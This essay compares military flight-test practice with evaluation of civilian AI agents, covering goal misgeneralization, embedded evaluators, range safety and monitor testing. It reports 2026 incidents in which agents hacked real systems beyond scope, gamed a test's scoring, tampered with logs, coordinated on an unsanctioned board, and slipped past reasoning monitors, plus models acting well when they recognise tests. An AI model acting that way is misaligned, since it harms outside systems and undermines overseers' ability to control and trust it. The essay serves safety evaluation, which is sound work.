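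Other explanations of a jet's decisions could miss the fault completely. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares the average reward for each action a simulated jet chose with the reward for the alternatives, over 1,000 fights. When the jet chose to shoot, shooting earned a higher reward than the other actions. This confirms that the action suited those fights. But if the assigned target manoeuvred hardest in all of them, software with the wrong goal would do just as well in this comparison.

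Current research on robots also examines the network's internal activity. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes probing from steering. Probing tests whether the network's internal activity contains some piece of information, and steering tests whether changing that activity changes what the robot does. A probe might find that the jet's network records which aircraft is assigned. But a network can carry information without using it, so testers would still have to alter that record and see whether the jet turned towards a different aircraft.

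*RoboIRS* (2026) combines the two techniques. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish the internal activity of successful runs from that of failed ones, then uses the difference to steer the robot while it works. For the jet, if the cues always appeared together in the recorded fights, the classifier would learn the difference between good and bad flying. Both goals involve good flying, so the classifier would not distinguish between them.

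The CoinRun software shows what such methods might find and how they could mislead. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), the agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its results, but when the decision to ask relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. The internal state apparently did not represent the coin. A run-time monitor may therefore find no sign that the software is in unfamiliar territory until it has gone wrong. However, a tester who could not find the coin anywhere in the network would have good reason for suspicion before anyone had moved a coin.

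Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, a part of the training system that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, its estimates rose near the end of the level, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, yet the part that chooses moves sent the agent straight through the wall. An inspector who read only the critic would have correctly concluded that something was wrong but identified the wrong goal.

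Engineers can avoid some of these problems by making the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a small grid containing lava, with a decision tree as its policy. Reading the tree was enough to show that the agent had only learned to follow a wall and avoid stepping into lava. As the researchers expected, it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. This was closer to incompetence than to goal misgeneralization, since the agent was no longer doing anything well, but it shows that inspection can reveal a shortcut. A tree that could fly a dogfight would be much harder to read.

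### Reasons to expect fewer wrong goals

Combat aircraft have some advantages over the agents in these experiments. An operator chooses the target, the commander limits the area and time, and the jet has a narrow job. The program that passes data to the learned tactics could also be hand-written code that sends full details only about the assigned aircraft. If the tactics software receives nothing about a friendly aircraft's turning rate, it cannot learn to chase that aircraft for turning hard.

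This is probably the best protection against the fault in the example, and it is much easier than trying to understand the network. But the tactics need some information about friendly aircraft to cooperate with them and stay out of their way. Even if designers leave out turning rates, software that receives positions several times a second can work out how hard an aircraft is turning.

Operators also approve the target but not how the jet attacks it. A jet that goes after the right aircraft could still have learned "get close" instead of "get into a safe firing position" if the two always coincided in training. The wrong goal would then affect everything the jet did on its way to the target.

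Narrow training helps only if the real missions are just as narrow. It can also make things worse, because fights over the same terrain with the same types of opponent leave more cues that coincide by accident. The software trained on CoinRun had a very narrow task and still learned the wrong goal. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that conflict is especially likely to produce unfamiliar situations, partly because adversaries try to disrupt AI systems. An enemy who learned of the jet's habit could exploit it by flying gently. *Off Target* also points out that improving a system with the wrong objective may make the outcome worse. For example, a software update that let the invented jet turn more tightly would make it better at catching friendly aircraft.

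### The "rogue drone" and the public record

The Air Force says the best-known example of a military drone with a wrong goal never happened. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for refusing it permission to attack. After its trainers deducted points for this, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* reports that Hamilton later admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that nobody in the Air Force had run such a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation".

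Even as a thought experiment, the story describes a badly written reward, because attacking the operator raised the drone's score. War on the Rocks, a national security outlet, argued that if the story had been true, it would have been an example of what testing is for. That is fair for this kind of fault, because training favours whatever scores well, so engineers watching the simulations would have had a good chance of seeing the attacks. But they couldn't see the fault in training with the jet that chases hard-turning aircraft, because it behaves perfectly in every fight they train it on.

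There appears to be no public record of a combat aircraft test designed to separate an intended goal from a learned substitute, or of a confirmed case of goal misgeneralization in a combat aircraft. CNAS applies the idea to national security, but its example is the CoinRun agent. The lack of public cases is weak evidence either way, because air forces publish few details of their tests and a programme that never tests for the difference would have no cases to report. DARPA's planned two-against-two flights would be a natural place to start, because they add a friendly aircraft that the software could chase by mistake.

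## What evaluators of civilian AI could borrow

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write code and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Like militaries, these companies have to learn how their software will behave before other people depend on it. In 2026 some of these agents broke out of tests and into real organisations' computers. Flight testers have long planned for a vehicle that leaves the range, so evaluators of civilian AI could start by borrowing from range safety.

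### Range safety

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. The contractor, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. They found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs.

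Anthropic described four cases of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The company's Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and no prompt listed the systems a model was allowed to attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. One took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

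Range staff would have asked for several things before such a test.

| On a flight range | In a hacking test | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the area where the vehicle could come down | List every system the agent may attack, with the owners' consent, and put the list in the prompt | The attack on the similarly named company |
| Check the boundary | Try to reach the internet from inside, and try to pass a message between environments | All four Anthropic cases, and the OpenAI message board |
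| Track the vehicle with the range's own instruments | Record network traffic where the agent cannot alter the record, and have someone watch it | The incident that went unnoticed from January to August |
| Keep a separate way to end the flight | Cut the connection automatically at the first contact with an unlisted address | Any of the long runs |
| Give the vehicle somewhere safe to go | Let the agent give up | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

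The boundary check is the easiest to adopt. Before each run, a short script could try to reach an outside address and block the test if it connected. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Someone also has to be responsible for the check. When one company supplies the model and another builds the exercise, each can assume the other has tested the boundary, whereas a flight range makes its own safety staff responsible.

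Isolation would not have helped in a fifth case, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A test like that would need a list of permitted addresses, or a person watching who could cut the connection. Either would cost little money but would make the test less realistic, which is the main drawback of range safety.

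Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. An aircraft's ground-collision monitor has the same weakness if it uses the same faulty position estimate as the mission software. A filter that blocks unlisted addresses doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it is closer to the simple, separate monitor that aircraft engineers favour.

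Air forces investigate when an aircraft crashes. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR's six days at OpenAI fell well short of a full accident inquiry, because the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better because it runs for eight weeks, can be extended by mutual consent, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

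### Who the testers answer to

Congress established the Pentagon's operational test office, whose director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Programme managers cannot choose or dismiss its testers. The equivalent for a general-purpose model would be a testing body that the developer did not select and could not dismiss. No such body had examined the models in the 2026 cases, but both companies promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

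Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace and equipment but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail.

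| | Operational test office | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law and Pentagon policy | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company, for six weeks |
| What testers can see | Test plans and results, plus training data and trained models where the AI testing manual applies | Roughly what an employee can | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
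| What others can keep out of the public report | Classified information | Some sensitive information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Power to block release | None over fielding, but it approves test plans and can direct further tests | None announced | None in the published terms |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore got the conclusions without most of the reasoning, though they at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

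METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was blunter, calling the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers had seen only the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, though it removed nothing. But the public might never hear about a review that a company had blocked, so it is hard to judge a veto by its public record.

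OpenAI's terms are stricter, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

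Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That seems right, though the pilots still go further than a check just before release. METR, for example, is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the whole arrangement. It argues that METR's staff have social ties to AI companies' employees, that there are too few of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot tell its supervisors to leave. The objection about authority is the most serious, and only a law could fully answer it. Even a law would not settle everything, since the operational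 test office has a legal basis and still lost most of its civilian posts on the Secretary's order.

Independent testing is also expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than the $300 million a year the Pentagon expected to save by shrinking its test office. Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies give it access and computing.

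Deep access also creates a security risk, because each evaluator that holds a company's secrets is another place they could be stolen from. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Keeping test tasks secret

Developers can train a general-purpose model, deliberately or not, to do well on any test they have seen. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game tests of whether they behave as intended. Withholding test tasks from developers would help, as it does for military image recognition.

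Some evaluators already bring their own tests. OpenAI says in its account of external testing that outside teams apply their own methods, and Transluce may run some of its own evaluations during its pilot. Anthropic keeps a test of biased reasoning out of its models' training, which prevents memorisation, but the test still loses some value each time the company learns the score.

Test tasks are harder to keep secret than a set of infrared pictures, because the model usually runs on the developer's computers and the developer could record every task as the evaluator submits it. The two sides need an agreement that nobody will train on those records, and a way to check that it is kept. Evaluators also have to protect the tasks from the model. The OpenAI agents attacked the scoring of their own test, which no image-recognition program is known to have done.

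If an evaluator needs 300 secret tasks and an expert takes eight hours to write and check each one, the set would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Replacing a third of the tasks after each major release would take another 800 hours each time. Secrecy also makes results harder for others to confirm. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Two or three evaluators could share a secret set and repeat each other's tests, but sharing would make a leak more likely.

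### Small steps and stopping rules

A build-up for an AI agent would start with little freedom and add more in steps. Testers might begin with one agent doing a one-hour task in a sealed environment. They could then allow longer tasks, then several agents at once, and only later some internet access. Before each step, they would write down what would make them stop, such as a single attempt to contact a system not on the approved list.

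Small steps could have revealed a good deal about Mythos 5. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the incident as a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. At a rate of 30%, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of showing the problem at least once:

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

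Nobody had run those ten, because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. A build-up limits the damage from conditions that testers failed to list, but the testers still have to encounter those conditions during testing.

Evaluators of AI have one large advantage over flight testers because they can run many trials at once. A jet would need 75 flights to complete the 299 trials in the earlier example. Even if each trial of an AI agent took 34 hours, as the longest of Anthropic's runs did, 299 copies could finish in a day and a half. The trials would not require months of good flying weather, though they would use computing time and somebody would have to read the results.

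Stopping rules are the weaker part of current practice. A dogfight must stop if the jets come within 1,000 feet of each other, a distance the test range can measure. It is evidently harder to tell whether a model has crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-assisted research, since METR thought the July models might have crossed it when the company had not said so. A threshold works as a stopping rule only if the developer and the evaluator agree beforehand what measurement would show that a model had reached it.

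The steps also have to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before the public does, so the model's first day of internal use should count as a step in the build-up. Testing this early causes delay, and competitors may not wait. Both companies have accepted some delay, however, and Cotra notes that each reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents.

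### Retesting after a change

Military testers test an AI model together with the rest of the system. For a civilian agent, that includes its instructions, tools, permissions and monitors, and the number of copies running. An unchanged model with new access to a company's payment system can do harm it could not do before, so new permissions should trigger a retest just as new training does.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies, including how they use and monitor AI internally. METR designed it to be repeated periodically instead of tying it to releases. A regular review can catch slow changes that never trigger a retest, such as staff gradually giving agents more freedom, but it can also arrive late. METR published its verdict on the risks from Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later, although it released a newer assessment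 of the company's research the same day.

Developers could use both approaches and reduce the work involved in the triggered tests through differential testing, as the Pentagon's manual recommends. To compare the new version with the old one, evaluators would need access to the old one for as long as its results still counted, and companies may not want to pay to keep it available.

### Measuring the supervisor

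An agent's supervisor may be a person who approves its actions, a program that watches for trouble, or both. METR has begun to test such arrangements. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise against part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. It also lists an exercise against OpenAI's internal monitoring, done with a Redwood Research employee and reported in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. Like adversarial tests of a jet, they show that the monitoring can fail but not how often.

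To measure that, testers could plant harmful actions in ordinary work at a realistic rate and record how many the reviewers caught, how long it took, and how much harmless work they stopped. Anthropic's search for further incidents suggests how rare real ones can be. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents, spanning seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

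One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. With an error rate of only 1 in 10,000, that person would raise about 920 false alarms, compared with seven real cases. Patriot crews in Iraq faced the same kind of imbalance, with far more friendly aircraft than missiles.

Anthropic therefore had Claude do the closer review. That is sensible at such a scale, but two Claude models may miss the same problems, much as two flight termination chains can fail together if they share a power supply. Testers should measure how well the person and the monitoring program work together, including in cases where the program wrongly reports that nothing happened. Planting these cases takes little effort, but the tests take up reviewers' time, and reviewers will probably need retesting each time the monitor changes.

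### What does not carry over

A jet has a physical envelope, so engineers can set a minimum altitude and build a monitor to enforce it, regardless of how the jet's tactics work. They can similarly limit an agent's spending, running time, network connections and number of copies. But there is no formula for the safety margin of a piece of advice, or of code with a deliberately planted flaw. Run-time limits can therefore restrict many of an agent's actions, but they are much less effective at controlling what it tells people.

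The uses of a general-purpose AI model are also open-ended. An air force can restrict a jet to certain missions and test those, but a general-purpose model has far more uses, and people keep inventing new ones. If people gave a model 100 million tasks a day and it did serious harm in 1 out of every 10 million, it would do serious harm ten times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without serious harm, and those trials would have to resemble what people actually asked for.

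A model may also recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulated replay, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to the real world. It is more dangerous to overestimate a model's safety because it behaves well when it recognises a test. If a model always did this and recognised 90% of tests, only about 30 of 299 clean trials would be informative, and the testers would not know which ones. Those 30 would rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%, rather than 1%.

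A developer can easily stop a model that runs only on its own computers. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, or a thief copies it, no stop order will reach every copy, and all the copies will have the same faults. Range safety depends on there being one vehicle in a known place, which isn't true of a released model, so the equivalent safety work has to happen before release.

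Cotra objects more broadly to borrowing the language of auditing. She thinks the auditing roles are worthwhile but that it is too early to talk of verification. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. OpenAI does now write safety cases, the structured arguments that British military engineers use, and Transluce will read some of the documentation, but the strength of a safety case still depends on the evidence for each of its claims.

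Cotra's objection is strong for claims about a model's goals but much weaker for the claim that a test environment cannot reach the internet, which an engineer can check in seconds. Companies could adopt range safety, stopping rules and planted tests of their supervisors now, while researchers work on the harder measurements. The Pentagon's AI testing manual leaves out reinforcement learning for much the same reason that Cotra gives, so the military has no finished method for evaluating learned goals that companies could borrow.

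### What air forces could borrow in return

AI evaluators have become good at explaining what they could not do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. DARPA could have done the same for the X-62A by saying that it had withheld the number of automatic safety trips, and by saying whether that number affected its confidence in the software. An enemy would learn very little from such a statement.

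Anthropic also released the whole transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. An air force could rarely publish the full record of a dogfight, because an opponent could search it for habits to exploit. It could instead show the record to testers from another service, or publish the method and keep the data secret.

One of Anthropic's methods, resampling, would suit a jet's simulator well. Researchers return to a chosen moment in a recorded run, sometimes change the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue many times. One Claude research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record. Air force testers could rerun a flight in which a jet correctly broke off an attack, to see whether it would do so in 95 reruns out of 100 or in 20.

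Evaluators of civilian AI also look for unwanted goals directly. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. The questions for a jet are simpler, and air forces could routinely run test fights that separate the assigned target from other cues.
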